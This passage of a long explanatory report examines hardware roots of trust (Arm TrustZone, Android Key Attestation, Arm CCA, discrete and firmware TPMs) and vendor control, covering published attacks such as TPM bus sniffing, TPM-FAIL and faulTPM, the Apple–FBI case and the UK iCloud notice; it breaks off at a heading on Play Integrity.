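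A worse problem with the Freescale chip was that its display unit and graphics processor shared one identity on the bus, so the filters couldn't tell them apart. The secure world had to let the display unit read its memory, which gave the graphics processor the same access. Android controlled the graphics processor and could have used it to attack the secure world.

Genode's developers concluded that using TrustZone does not by itself give a product any meaningful security. The boards they examined are old, and current phone chips may be much better. But Arm's *SoC and CPU System-Wide Approach to Security* still presents TrustZone as a foundation on which chip designers choose the components they need, so security can vary from chip to chip.

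### Who the vendor is

The table lists the parties that share the vendor's work on an Android phone with TrustZone. One company may have more than one role. Samsung, for example, makes phones and has its own trusted operating system.

| Party | What it supplies | Why others must trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | The processor design and open-source reference firmware | A design flaw could affect every licensee |
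| Chipmaker | The SoC, its first start-up code and its bus filters | It determines what the isolation covers |
| Trusted-OS supplier | The software at S-EL1 | Its code can read every trusted application's memory |
| Phone maker | The finished device and its firmware | It helps decide which secure software the phone accepts |
| Authors of trusted applications | Payment, video, fingerprint and key services | A bug may give attackers a way into the secure world |
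| Google | Android and the root certificate for attestation | It decides which hardware to endorse |

Several of these parties may sign code. Secure boot covers the monitor, the trusted operating system and the boot loader for Android. The trusted operating system, or a privileged application within it, then authenticates the other trusted applications. The chipmaker and the phone maker decide who holds each signing key in each product, because Arm's architecture doesn't specify it, and a phone's owner will rarely know what they decided.

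Owners can't normally install anything in the secure world. Genode's developers looked for a cheap development board that would let them, but found none among those from Samsung, Texas Instruments, NVIDIA and others. In almost all cases, the chip's built-in code had switched to the normal world before the boot loader started. Arm's reference board did allow it, but cost about a hundred times the usual price.

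Outside companies have had more success, but they need a vendor's permission. In 2012 Arm set up a joint venture with the smartcard companies Gemalto and Giesecke & Devrient. The head of Giesecke & Devrient promised "an open, trusted application environment" that companies could manage over the air (ARM, 2012). Azeria Labs reported in 2020 that phones once accepted only preinstalled trusted applications, but newer phones could also load them from downloaded apps. Huang and colleagues nevertheless describe the secure world as closed to third-party developers, because vendors fear that a faulty trusted application would endanger the whole system. Both accounts can be true if installation has become technically easier but vendors still decide who may install trusted applications.

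GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body, tries to make the suppliers interchangeable. It publishes common programming interfaces and runs certification schemes for TEEs. In principle, a payment company could write one trusted application for several trusted operating systems. But Huang and colleagues found that differences between these systems still made porting costly, so the standard seems to have only partly solved the problem.

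OP-TEE lets a chipmaker start from a trusted operating system whose source code anyone can read and change. This removes the dependence on a single supplier and lets outsiders look for bugs. A phone's owner still can't replace the trusted operating system, because the phone only starts versions signed with a key it accepts. The published source also doesn't show which version a particular phone is running.

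### Android Key Attestation

A signature doesn't show whether the key that made it was in the secure world or in an ordinary file. Android Key Attestation gives a bank's server evidence of where the key is. When an app creates a key, it can include a challenge from its server. KeyMint generates the key inside the secure hardware and signs a certificate for the public half, which also states where the key is, how the app may use it and how the phone started up. Further certificates link this one to a root key held by Google. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, the challenge may be empty, in which case the server can't use it to check that the attestation is new.

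The app sends the chain to the server. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers not to check the chain on the phone, where a compromised copy of Android could falsify the result. The server should confirm that the chain ends in a Google root, that every signature is valid, and that Google has not revoked any of the certificates.

The server also has to read the right certificate. Someone with a genuine attested key could use it to sign another certificate with false claims about a second key. They could then add that certificate to the end of the chain, and all the signatures would be valid. Google therefore tells servers to trust only the attestation data nearest the root, because the secure hardware did not issue any that comes after it.

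The boot information shows whether the phone started an approved operating system. Recent versions report the boot state, the key that verified the operating system, and a hash of everything verified, according to attestation.app, the website of an app for checking Android devices. If the owner unlocks the boot loader to install a different system, the phone deletes its existing keys or makes them unusable, according to A-SIT Plus, and later attestations report the phone as unlocked.

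The certificate also gives one of three security levels.

| Level | Where the key is | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Software | In Android | No hardware protection |
| TrustedEnvironment | In a TEE on the main chip, usually TrustZone | Malware in Android |
| StrongBox | In a separate secure chip | Malware in Android and many physical attacks |

An attestation at the software level proves very little, because its signing key is in Android's public source code and anyone can use it. StrongBox, which Google recommends for government identity documents, requires a chip that has passed a recognised certification or a laboratory test against highly capable attackers. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* lets credential issuers choose the minimum level and sets TrustedEnvironment as the default. Android's practice thus supports Arm's economic argument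 for most uses, but Android uses a separate chip for the most sensitive ones.

Android's compatibility rules, in a copy published by Unplugged, allow a secure environment based on a hypervisor instead of TrustZone, even at the middle level. The attestation therefore identifies a class of protection and doesn't guarantee that every phone at that level is equally well built.

Google says a valid certificate chain to its root shows that the key is in "hardware that Google believes to be secure". Google didn't design most of that hardware, and neither Arm nor the chipmaker provides the root signature. A phone maker outside Google's programme may set up its own root, but Google isn't aware of any that has. So although many companies build the secure world on Android phones, nearly all outsiders who rely on this attestation depend on Google's endorsement.

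Google's role has also grown. Phone makers used to install attestation keys at the factory, and some leaked. Under the replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, the phone gets certificates from Google's servers after it leaves the factory and renews them regularly. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* explains that each app receives a different attestation key, and that Google divides the work between servers so it can't match those keys to a device. Phones that launch with Android 16 support only this method.

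Google also introduced a new root in February 2026 and scheduled phones with remote provisioning to use it exclusively from 10 April. Older phones with factory keys stay on the old root, so a server has to accept both. A bank that failed to add the new root would reject genuine phones.

### Secure EL2 and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

When several suppliers share the secure world, each one's code can endanger the others. Mann (2018), writing for Arm in *Architecting a more Secure world with isolation and virtualization*, explained that a device might need more than one trusted operating system, together with firmware from the chipmaker, the phone maker or both. Nothing isolated the code at S-EL1 from the rest of the system, which made the secure world difficult and expensive to audit.

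Version 8.4 of Arm's architecture added Secure EL2, which lets a hypervisor in the secure world give each trusted operating system its own memory, so a flaw in one supplier's system need not expose another's secrets. Everyone still has to trust the hypervisor and the monitor.

The Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which Arm introduced in 2021, keeps the normal and secure worlds and adds a Realm world for confidential virtual machines and a Root world for the monitor. Code in the Realm and secure worlds can read normal-world memory but not each other's, and only code in the Root world can access the memory of all four worlds.

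In CCA, the processor checks each memory access against a table that records which world owns each piece of memory, and only the monitor can change that table. This would prevent an attacker who took over the trusted operating system from turning off the isolation, which Huang and colleagues say is possible with TrustZone. CCA also requires memory encryption for every world except the normal one, and includes hardware attestation of the virtual machine and the platform beneath it.

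The main change for outside developers is that they can run their own code in the Realm world without having to get it into the vendor's secure world. The normal-world hypervisor still creates the virtual machine, decides when it runs and controls the interrupts it receives. Huang and colleagues warn that a malicious hypervisor could use those interrupts to cause unexpected behaviour.

When Huang and colleagues made their comparison in 2024, no commercial device had CCA enabled. They imitated it with modified firmware on an older board that lacked CCA's memory checks and encryption, so their results only estimate its performance. Computation took about as long as under TrustZone, and memory-heavy work was slower. Reading and writing files was faster, because under TrustZone OP-TEE relies on the normal world to handle files. Devices with earlier processors can't gain CCA through a software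 update, because the memory checks are in the hardware.

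## Discrete TPMs and the case for a separate chip

In an Android phone's secure world, code from several companies runs on the main chip. A discrete TPM keeps its keys and its record of start-up on a separate chip, which can come from a company that makes neither the processor nor the operating system.

The original reason for a separate chip is that software can't reliably check itself. Malware with the same privileges as a virus scanner can switch the scanner off. The record of which software has started therefore needs to be somewhere the computer's software can add to it but not rewrite it.

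### The Trusted Computing Group's argument

The Trusted Computing Group's core public specification, the *TPM 2.0 Library*, describes what each TPM command does. It reached version 185 in March 2026, and the International Organization for Standardization adopted an earlier version as a standard in 2015. A program written for one company's TPM should work with another's. Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Nuvoton all make discrete TPMs, so a computer maker that loses confidence in one supplier can switch to another.

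Most discrete TPMs also have a certificate under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories test a product against a published list of requirements. For TPMs, the list includes resistance to side-channel attacks, which work out a secret from measurements such as timing or power use.

The Trusted Computing Group's *How the TPM will protect computing devices over the next 25 years* (2025) ranks discrete TPMs as the most secure, followed by "integrated TPMs" and then firmware TPMs. An integrated TPM is dedicated hardware inside a chip that also does other work. It resists software bugs but is not specifically designed to resist tampering. The group also claims that a discrete TPM ensures a device "will not be hacked even via sophisticated measures", but the attacks described below contradict this.

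The TPM standard doesn't require a separate chip. It also allows a TPM that runs as code on the main processor in a special mode, and gives TrustZone as an example. The benefit of a public specification therefore applies to every kind of TPM, and the case for a discrete one has to rest on its tamper resistance and its separate maker.

### Recording a start-up

A TPM has a set of platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. The registers that record start-up begin at zero. Software can't write a value of its choice into them. It can only "extend" a register with a new measurement, and the TPM then calculates

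new = H(old || measurement)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two values end to end.

Suppose a computer starts in three steps, with firmware, a boot loader and a kernel whose measurements are F, B and K. With measured boot, the register goes through these values:

P1 = H(0 || F)

P2 = H(P1 || B)

P3 = H(P2 || K)

SHA-256 values are 64 characters long, so a toy version is easier to follow. Its "hash" is the last two digits of 3 × old + measurement, with F = 17, B = 42 and K = 58.

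| Start-up | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17 | 93 | 37 |
| Boot loader altered, so B = 43 | 17 | 94 | 40 |
| Boot loader and kernel in the wrong order | 17 | 09 | 69 |

Changing one component or swapping two gives a different final value. In the toy version, an attacker could then restore the original value. Extending the register from 40 with a measurement of 17 gives 3 × 40 + 17 = 137, which puts the register back at 37. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs. An altered boot loader can't undo the record either, because its hash is in the register before it starts. Only resetting the TPM clears these registers.

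The final value shows that something changed but not what, so the computer also keeps an event log, a list of the individual measurements, in ordinary memory. Malware can edit the log, but anyone who repeats the calculation with the edited entries will get a value that doesn't match the register.

### Quotes and the keys behind them

A TPM's attestation is called a quote. The exchange follows the same steps as the bank example, except that the verifier also names the registers it needs. The TPM hashes the values of those registers and signs the hash together with the verifier's challenge. The computer sends the event log along with the quote. Besides the usual checks, the verifier recalculates the register values from the log, confirms that they match the quote, and compares each entry with the software it accepts.

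A TPM's endorsement key identifies the chip, and the TPM's maker normally signs a certificate for the key's public half. If the TPM used this key with every online service, the services could compare records and recognise the same computer. The TPM therefore signs quotes with separate attestation keys, and an owner can create a different one for each service.

Before certifying a new attestation key, a certificate authority has to confirm that the key is inside a genuine TPM. The authority encrypts a secret so that only the chip with the certified endorsement key can read it, and attaches the new key's identity. The TPM releases the secret only if it also holds that attestation key. Once the computer sends the secret back, the authority can certify the new key without naming the chip it belongs to.

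Malware might write a false quote and ask the TPM to sign it as ordinary data. To prevent this, the TPM begins every genuine quote with a fixed value and will not use an attestation key to sign data from outside the chip that begins with the same value.

The endorsement certificate doesn't show which computer the chip is in. An infected computer could pass the verifier's challenge to a healthy one and return the healthy one's quote. The computer's maker can address this with a platform certificate, which links a particular TPM to a particular machine.

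### Sealing

Sealing encrypts data so that the TPM will decrypt it only while certain registers hold certain values. The best-known use is BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows. By default, it seals the disk's master key to four registers that cover the firmware, the boot loader and BitLocker's start-up. If the registers hold the expected values, the TPM releases the key and Windows starts normally. If malware has changed the boot loader, the TPM doesn't release the key, and BitLocker prompts for a recovery key.

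The TPM has little storage of its own, so the sealed data usually stays on the disk. The chip keeps a random seed and uses it to derive the keys that protect this data. The owner can have the TPM replace the seed, which makes everything sealed under the old one unreadable.

A legitimate firmware update changes the registers too. Apple handles this with a signed list of the new version's measurements. Similarly, TPM 2.0 lets the owner seal data to a public key instead of to fixed register values. The TPM then accepts any set of values that the holder of the matching private key has signed. This makes updates easier, but whoever holds that key decides which software can open the data.

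### What the chip can't check

A TPM offers a fixed set of commands for hashing, signing, sealing and managing keys. The user's programs, such as a banking app or disk encryption, run on the main processor. Once the TPM has unsealed a disk key, the key is in ordinary memory, where malware in the kernel can read it. Signing keys are better protected because they can stay in the chip.

The TPM also can't detect what the processor is running. It relies on a small piece of start-up code, usually from the computer's maker, to measure the firmware accurately and supply the first hash. If that code ran altered firmware but reported the hash of the genuine version, the register would hold the expected value and the TPM would sign it. An AI agent's log would have the same weakness if the agent put the log's hash into a register.

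Nor will a quote reveal an attacker who breaks into a running kernel through a bug without loading any new measured file.

When a computer's measurements are wrong, a TPM can make start-up fail only indirectly, by withholding a sealed key that the system needs. The Trusted Computing Group's article gives the impression that the TPM itself stops the computer from starting, but the group's own standard describes only measured boot, which records an insecure state without preventing it.

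### Four designs compared

| | Secure Enclave | TrustZone | Discrete TPM | Firmware TPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Separate processor on the SoC | A mode of the main processor | Separate chip on the circuit board | Software in a TEE from the processor's maker |
| Who can load code | Apple | Chipmaker, phone maker and firms they approve | TPM maker | Processor maker |
| Exposure of the connection | Mostly inside the SoC, with encrypted links to outside parts | Inside the SoC, though external memory may be unencrypted | Wires on the board, unencrypted by default | No external wires for TPM commands |
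| Protection against physical attack | Voltage and clock monitors, encrypted memory, separate Secure Storage Component | Depends on the chipmaker | Tamper-resistant and usually certified | Depends on the TEE |
| Public specification | No, only Apple's own description | Yes for the architecture, often not for the software | Yes for the commands, usually not for the firmware | Yes for the commands, usually not for the TEE |
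| Who endorses keys | Apple | Usually Google, on Android | Usually the TPM maker | Usually the processor maker |
| Who can update the firmware | Apple | Holders of the signing keys | TPM maker, often through the computer maker | Processor maker, often through the computer maker |
| Owner's control | Can use keys and authorise updates | Very little | Can create keys, set sealing rules and clear the TPM | The same commands as a discrete TPM |

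The owner has the most control in the two TPM columns. A company that runs its own servers can create attestation keys, act as its own verifier and decide which measurements to accept, while Apple's App Attest offers no comparable control.

### Listening to the wires

The weakness of a separate chip is its connection to the processor. Under BitLocker's default setting, the TPM releases the disk key at start-up without any input from the user. Someone who steals a switched-off laptop can turn it on and record the key as it crosses the circuit board. The chip's tamper resistance doesn't help because the chip is working normally.

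Nurmi, writing for the security company WithSecure, extracted a BitLocker key in this way with publicly available tools at a reasonable cost. For *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024), the security firm NVISO used a Dell Latitude E5470 running Windows 11 Professional, which was fairly old but which NVISO considered representative of most corporate laptops with a discrete TPM. Secura's *TPM sniffing attacks against non-BitLocker targets* describes these attacks as inherent to the design, since a separate chip has to communicate with the processor.

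As a defence, the TPM 2.0 specification provides for encrypting the sensitive parts of the messages. According to Security Innovation's *Stopping bus sniffing with TPM encryption*, the processor and the TPM agree on a shared key, so an eavesdropper can't read the traffic without actively tampering with it. An attacker could still place a device between the two chips to impersonate the TPM during the key agreement. To prevent this, the software needs a reliable copy of the real TPM's public key. Dell notes that the Trusted Computing Group has published guidance on passive and active attacks.

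However, this defence only works if software uses it. Bureau Veritas' *TPM Sniffing Attacks Against Non-Bitlocker Targets*, another copy of the Secura study, compared BitLocker on Windows 10 with five Linux-based tools and concluded that parameter encryption "simply isn't used in practice". Some of these products may have changed since. The failure is in the software rather than the TPM, but it still exposes the laptop owner's data.

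A simpler defence is to make the user enter a PIN before the TPM releases the key. A thief who doesn't know the PIN then has no key to record. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* points out that the TPM also limits the number of guesses. Dell recommends a start-up password for the same purpose, because it halts the computer before the key crosses the wires. Both are less convenient for the user, and neither is BitLocker's default.

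An attacker with access to the wires can also falsify the record of which software started. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier attacks that corrupted the registers holding this record by short-circuiting pins on the connection. If the TPM resets while the processor keeps running, an attacker can extend the empty registers with the measurements of a healthy start-up. Encrypting the disk key in transit doesn't prevent this.

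### Flaws inside certified chips

Moghimi and colleagues also tested whether attackers could extract keys from TPMs without opening them. They measured how long firmware TPMs from Intel and discrete ones from STMicroelectronics, Infineon and Nuvoton took to make signatures with ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve method. ECDSA needs a fresh secret random number, k, for every signature. One half of the signature is a public value r that depends on k, and the other half is

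s = k⁻¹(H(m) + dr) mod n

where H(m) is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Everything here except k and d is public, so anyone who learned k for a single signature could work out d.

Intel's firmware TPM and the STMicroelectronics chip both finished signing sooner when k began with zeros, so a fast signature revealed a few bits of k. The bits from one signature aren't enough to solve the equation for d, but a technique called lattice reduction can find d by combining the bits from many signatures.

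With Intel's TPM, the researchers needed 78 signatures in which the first four bits of k were zero. This happens in one signature out of 16, so they needed about

78 × 16 = 1,248

signatures in total, which they could collect in under four minutes. The STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000. In another test, an attacker on the same local network recovered the private key of a server that used Intel's TPM by timing 45,000 connections to it, without any access to the machine itself.

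These results weaken the argument from certification. The STMicroelectronics chip was certified at Common Criteria EAL 4+, and the requirements for that certificate explicitly covered timing. Laboratories had tested the chip for this kind of flaw and missed it.

The findings also offer some support for public standards and competing makers. The shared interfaces let Moghimi and colleagues use one analysis tool on all four companies' products. Buyers had alternatives, since Nuvoton's chip took the same time for every ECDSA signature and Infineon's varied in a way that didn't seem exploitable. The researchers reported the flaw to Intel in February 2019, and Intel released a fix that November. STMicroelectronics learned of its flaw in May and had an updated version that passed the researchers' tests by September.

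Infineon's TPMs had a different problem, known as ROCA, which affected keys for the older RSA method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the method is secure only if nobody can work out the primes. Moghimi and colleagues recount that Nemec and colleagues found a special structure in the primes generated on Infineon's TPMs, which let them recover a private key from the public key alone.

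An attacker therefore needed no access to the computer, since people share public keys freely. Neither isolation nor tamper resistance could help, because the attacker could work out the private key from the public key without extracting it from the chip. Fixing the firmware doesn't strengthen keys that a chip has already made, so owners also have to replace those keys.

The public specification has had problems too. *faulTPM* (2023), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, describes how Han and colleagues used power management to reset and forge the registers. One of their two methods exploited an unclear part of the TPM 2.0 specification, which shows that a flaw in a public document can go unreported for years.

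### An attack on AMD's firmware TPM

A firmware TPM avoids the exposed wires, and it costs a computer maker less because it needs no extra chip. Many consumer laptops have only this kind, and Windows 11 officially requires some kind of TPM 2.0. But a firmware TPM is only as secure as the environment it runs in, which on AMD's processors is a small security processor inside the main chip.

The Berlin researchers attacked this security processor in AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. They briefly disturbed its supply voltage at the right moment, which made it accept start-up code that AMD had not signed. They then used their own code to extract the chip's unique secret that protects the firmware TPM's stored data, and could decrypt all of that data.

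The equipment cost less than $200, and the attack took two to three hours of physical access. Repeating it on the same computer took about 15 minutes because the researchers already had the chip's secret. Tom's Hardware's *AMD TPM Exploit* reports that the researchers believe Intel's equivalent hardware prevents this type of attack.

Recording the traffic of a discrete TPM gives a thief whatever key crosses the wires at the time. The attack on AMD exposes the TPM's entire contents, including keys protected by a PIN. This matters most for people who have followed the advice to set a PIN. According to *faulTPM*, Windows allows one guess every ten minutes after 32 wrong ones. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. Once an attacker has the TPM's contents, that limit no longer applies, and BitLocker's protection depends on how hard the PIN is to guess. A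 disk-encryption program that relies on the TPM to check the PIN, without using the PIN in the encryption, can lose its protection completely.

AMD's *fTPM Voltage Fault Injection*, an August 2023 security bulletin, rates the problem as high severity and lists Zen 1 processors as affected too. AMD believes that the attack works only on individual machines and needs prolonged physical access, and that these products are not meant to resist physical attacks. It also believes that computers with a separate embedded security controller can be defended, and recommends that computer makers look into this option.

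AMD's answer is reasonable for malware and for attacks on many machines at once. It is much less reassuring for the owner of a stolen laptop, who uses disk encryption because someone else may have the machine for hours. AMD's suggested defence also relies on additional security hardware, which somewhat supports the case for a separate chip.

Whether a discrete or firmware TPM better protects a stolen laptop depends on the settings. With BitLocker's default, which requires no PIN, a discrete TPM may be the easier target, because recording a signal is simpler than disturbing a processor's voltage at exactly the right moment. With a PIN, a discrete TPM is stronger than AMD's affected firmware TPMs, because it still limits guesses and nobody has shown that $200 of equipment can extract its entire contents.

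### Dividing the trust

Microsoft's Pluton is a security processor inside the main chip of some computers with AMD, Intel or Qualcomm processors, and it can serve as the computer's TPM. Like the Trusted Computing Group's integrated TPM, it is dedicated hardware, and it has no wires on the circuit board for a thief to tap. Microsoft designed it, writes its firmware and can update it through Windows Update, which could get fixes to users sooner than updates that have to pass through each computer maker. But this also gives Microsoft a role in the hardware that is supposed to check Windows, an overlap that a discrete TPM can avoid.

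A discrete TPM also requires trust in its vendor, which writes the firmware, signs the updates and normally certifies the endorsement key. As with Apple's UID, an owner can't easily confirm that nobody kept a copy of the chip's seed at the factory. The public standard describes how the chip should respond to each command but not the code inside it, a gap that open-source security chips try to close.

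A separate chip limits what each company can do. The TPM maker doesn't handle the user's programs or memory. The processor maker might be able to misuse a signing key in the TPM while the computer is running, but it can't copy the key or certify a false TPM under another company's name.

However, an attacker who corrupted either company could forge an attestation, using a false certificate from the TPM maker or false measurements from the computer maker's start-up code. A verifier who relies on a quote therefore has to trust both companies.

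## The case against sole vendor control

Security engineers call a component "trusted" if it can break the security policy, a usage that can surprise outsiders. The Cambridge researcher Ross Anderson (2003) attributes this definition to the US Department of Defense in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*. In this sense, patients trust their doctor with their records even if they dislike him, because he could leak them.

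By this definition, everyone who uses a Secure Enclave, a TrustZone phone or a TPM trusts its vendor, whatever they think of the company. Critics object to five powers the vendor holds. It can sign new code for the protected part of the chip, certify a key that is not in genuine hardware, revoke or refuse a device, keep or leak secrets at manufacture, and withhold the design from inspection. A defence against one of these powers may not protect against another.

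### The trusted-computing disputes

The argument began in the early 2000s, when the Trusted Computing Group was promoting its first security chips and Microsoft was planning Palladium, a protected part of Windows that would use them. Anderson counted TrustZone among the hardware features that would support such systems. He compared the result to making everyone use the same bank or lawyer. Whoever ran the servers that approved hardware and software could blacklist a document on every computer at once, and courts or government agencies might take over that control without the owners knowing.

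In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman called trusted computing "treacherous computing" and objected to computers that take orders from someone other than their owner. Stallman founded the free-software movement, which holds that users should be able to study and change the programs they run.

Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Seth Schoen (2003) made a narrower case in *Trusted Computing*. He accepted that isolated memory and sealed storage would make computers safer, and he rejected the common charge that the new machines couldn't run old software. He objected to attestation that an owner can't falsify. Some banks at the time "required" Microsoft's browser, and customers with other browsers set them to imitate it, which attestation would prevent. Supporters replied that attestation was voluntary, but Schoen thought this choice meant little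 if people who refused lost access to a service.

Schoen's remedy was "Owner Override", which would let an owner who was physically at the computer have it attest to any software she chose, whether or not it was running. A virus couldn't do this, so a remote party could still detect changes made without the owner's knowledge. Schoen admitted that with the override, online games couldn't use attestation to stop cheats, and nobody could rely on a calculation done on a stranger's machine. Attestation would also be of little use to a bank when the phone's owner is the fraudster.

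An IBM author replied to Anderson in *tcpa rebuttal* that the technology was neutral. He personally called copy protection "stupid", but thought it absurd to condemn the hardware because someone could run a bad application on it. He compared it to encryption, which people had accepted as a tool even though terrorists can use it too. The comparison works for sealed storage, which owners can use for their own purposes. It works less well for attestation, because people who encrypt a file control the key, while the owner of an attesting computer can't make its key sign a false report.

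The early forecasts were partly wrong. Anderson warned that by 2008 switching trusted computing off might have intolerable consequences. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman concluded that the TPMs then in PCs were not dangerous, because they had failed to enforce copy protection. He withdrew that conclusion in 2022, citing TPM 2.0 and the checks that Google had built into Android.

### Signing new code: Apple and the FBI

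On 2 December 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, had used for his county job. The county owned the phone and agreed to a search, but nobody knew the passcode. In the U.S. government's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2016), prosecutors told the court that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" to help.

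The court granted their request on 16 February 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple's help to achieve three things:

1. bypass or disable the function that could erase the phone after too many wrong passcodes;
2. let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them on the screen;
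3. remove any delay between attempts that the software added.

The order suggested that Apple write and sign a software image that would run from the phone's working memory, leave the stored system and data unchanged, and work only on this phone. Apple could keep the phone on its premises and give the FBI remote access. The order did not require Apple to hand over its signing key or to decrypt the phone itself.

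The FBI would still have had to guess the passcode on the phone, because the encryption combined it with a hardware key that nobody could read out. Each guess took about 80 milliseconds, so all 10,000 four-digit codes would have needed

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. The security company Trail of Bits' *Apple can comply with the FBI court order* (2016) allowed half an hour. It also explained why the FBI couldn't load such software without Apple: the phone checks for Apple's signature first. The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave, and iOS itself enforced the delays and the erasure, so one signed update could remove both.

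Apple asked the court to cancel the order. According to EPIC's *Apple Opposes FBI Decryption Order* (2016), it argued that the order violated the First and Fifth Amendments to the US Constitution and that the case would affect hundreds of millions of people. On 20 March an outside company showed FBI leaders a way into the phone, and on 28 March the government reported that it had the data. The next day's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* withdrew the first order and dismissed both sides' motions as moot, so the court never decided Apple's challenge. The phone held only work information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

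The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) later found that this company had been almost 90 percent of the way to a solution when the government went to court. The FBI unit responsible for phone evidence hadn't made sure that the unit working with the company was consulted. The first unit's chief was unhappy that the case against Apple could no longer go forward. Some officials evidently wanted a legal precedent as well as the phone's contents. Apple's refusal didn't keep the FBI out, since an outsider found a flaw that could be exploited without Apple's signature.

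In the iPhones of 2016, the Secure Enclave stopped malware in iOS from removing the limits on passcode guesses, but it didn't stop Apple. Trail of Bits at first shared the common assumption that a newer iPhone would have defeated the order, then changed its mind. Apple had already lengthened the Secure Enclave's passcode delays through an update without erasing anyone's phone, so it could presumably shorten them the same way. An attack would need two signed updates instead of one. Schneier (2016) likewise wrote in *Decrypting an iPhone for the FBI* that every iPhone accepted Apple-signed software without the passcode. Gruber (2016) collected reports to the same effect, one of which cited Apple.

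Later iPhones would make compliance much harder, if they work as Apple describes. The order proposed loading the software through Device Firmware Update (DFU) mode, a start-up state for installing firmware. Apple says that, from the A10 chip onward, the hardware denies access to passcode-protected data when a phone starts in that mode. Keys bound to the enclave's software also stop a replacement version from decrypting old data unless the owner has authorised that version. In phones released since autumn 2020, the separate Secure Storage Component counts passcode attempts, and its code is in read-only memory, where a software update shouldn't be able to change it.

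Apple therefore probably couldn't comply with the same order for a recent iPhone that was locked and freshly restarted. Apple would still have power over phones in daily use, because an owner might accept a harmful update that Apple signed.

Few people could notice software made for a single phone, because it never reaches the researchers who examine ordinary updates. A relying party could notice a changed measurement, but it usually gets its list of acceptable measurements from the vendor. On TrustZone phones, the limits on such software depend on the chipmaker and the phone maker, because the architecture doesn't require anything like Apple's software-bound keys.

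### Government pressure in secret: the UK and iCloud

The British government's dispute with Apple, which began in 2025, concerns cloud services, not the Secure Enclave, but it shows how a state can pressure a vendor without the public knowing.

Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an option since 2022, encrypts iCloud backups, photos and notes so that Apple can't read them. Without it, Apple keeps the keys and can hand over the data when the law requires, as IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains. In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a "technical capability notice" under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Companies generally may not reveal that they have received one.

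Some details came out through the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. A tribunal document that August was based on "assumed facts", which let the judges discuss the notice in public without confirming that it existed. According to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, the notice required Apple to "provide and maintain a capability to disclose" backup data for iCloud users anywhere in the world. It did not authorise bulk surveillance. Officials would still need warrants, though a single warrant could cover several people.

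AP (2025) reported that Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain in February 2025, after the Washington Post revealed the demand. Apple began its legal challenge in March. The Home Office wanted the whole case heard in secret, but the Investigatory Powers Tribunal refused in April, after receiving objections from the BBC and nine other media organisations, several campaign groups and five members of the US Congress.

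Britain dropped the worldwide demand after months of negotiation with the Trump administration, and reportedly replaced it with a notice that didn't apply to US users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first case, though a separate case by campaign groups was expected to continue, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Henrys reports in *Apple launches new legal challenge* that Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026 about access to British users' backups. The government says it supports strong encryption but that the police must be able to read communications when necessary and proportionate, for example to prevent terrorism or child sexual abuse.

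The latest ruling came on 19 November 2026 and is listed as *Apple Inc v Home Secretary and others* in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal*. The judges found that the government had not shown that confirming it had given Apple a notice would harm national security, according to The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data*. They did not cancel the notice. According to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*, the final hearing is expected in 2027, and British users still can't have Advanced Data Protection.

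According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the Act does not let the government decide which security features a company may offer. If that argument fails, the consequences could reach beyond iCloud. However, Apple would have to write and sign new code to weaken the Secure Enclave, whereas it only has to keep holding the keys to ordinary iCloud backups to keep them readable. Recent hardware also limits what such code could do to a locked phone.

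The public learned of the demand through a leak, and Apple then withdrew the feature openly. If a company had quietly complied, its customers might have seen no change.

### Certifying a false key

False certification works without the victim's device. Anyone who has a certified key in an ordinary file can claim that the key is in secure hardware and that the phone started an approved operating system, and the bank's usual checks will pass.

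This can happen without a dishonest vendor, as the leak of Android attestation keys from phone makers showed. Anyone with a leaked key could sign certificates linked to Google's root for any number of imaginary phones. Google's first defence is to publish a list of revoked certificates that servers should no longer accept. But somebody has to discover the leak before Google can add the certificate, and the list only helps servers that check it.

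Revocation can also hurt honest owners. Phone makers put the same attestation key in large batches of phones so that nobody could use it to track one person. If one copy leaks and Google revokes the certificate, every phone in the batch loses its means of attestation.

Remote Key Provisioning reduces both problems. The factory has no private attestation key to lose, because each phone generates its own, and Google can stop renewing one device's certificates without affecting the rest. However, it also gives Google more power to refuse a device, since each phone must keep getting new certificates from Google.

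Apple's App Attest has been centralised from the start. TPM makers mostly certify their own chips, but a verifier that accepts chips from every maker is exposed to the mistakes of the least careful one. A company can avoid this by accepting only the keys of its own machines. For a bank with millions of customers, the best sign of a compromised key may be that it appears in too many places.

### Refusing a device: Play Integrity

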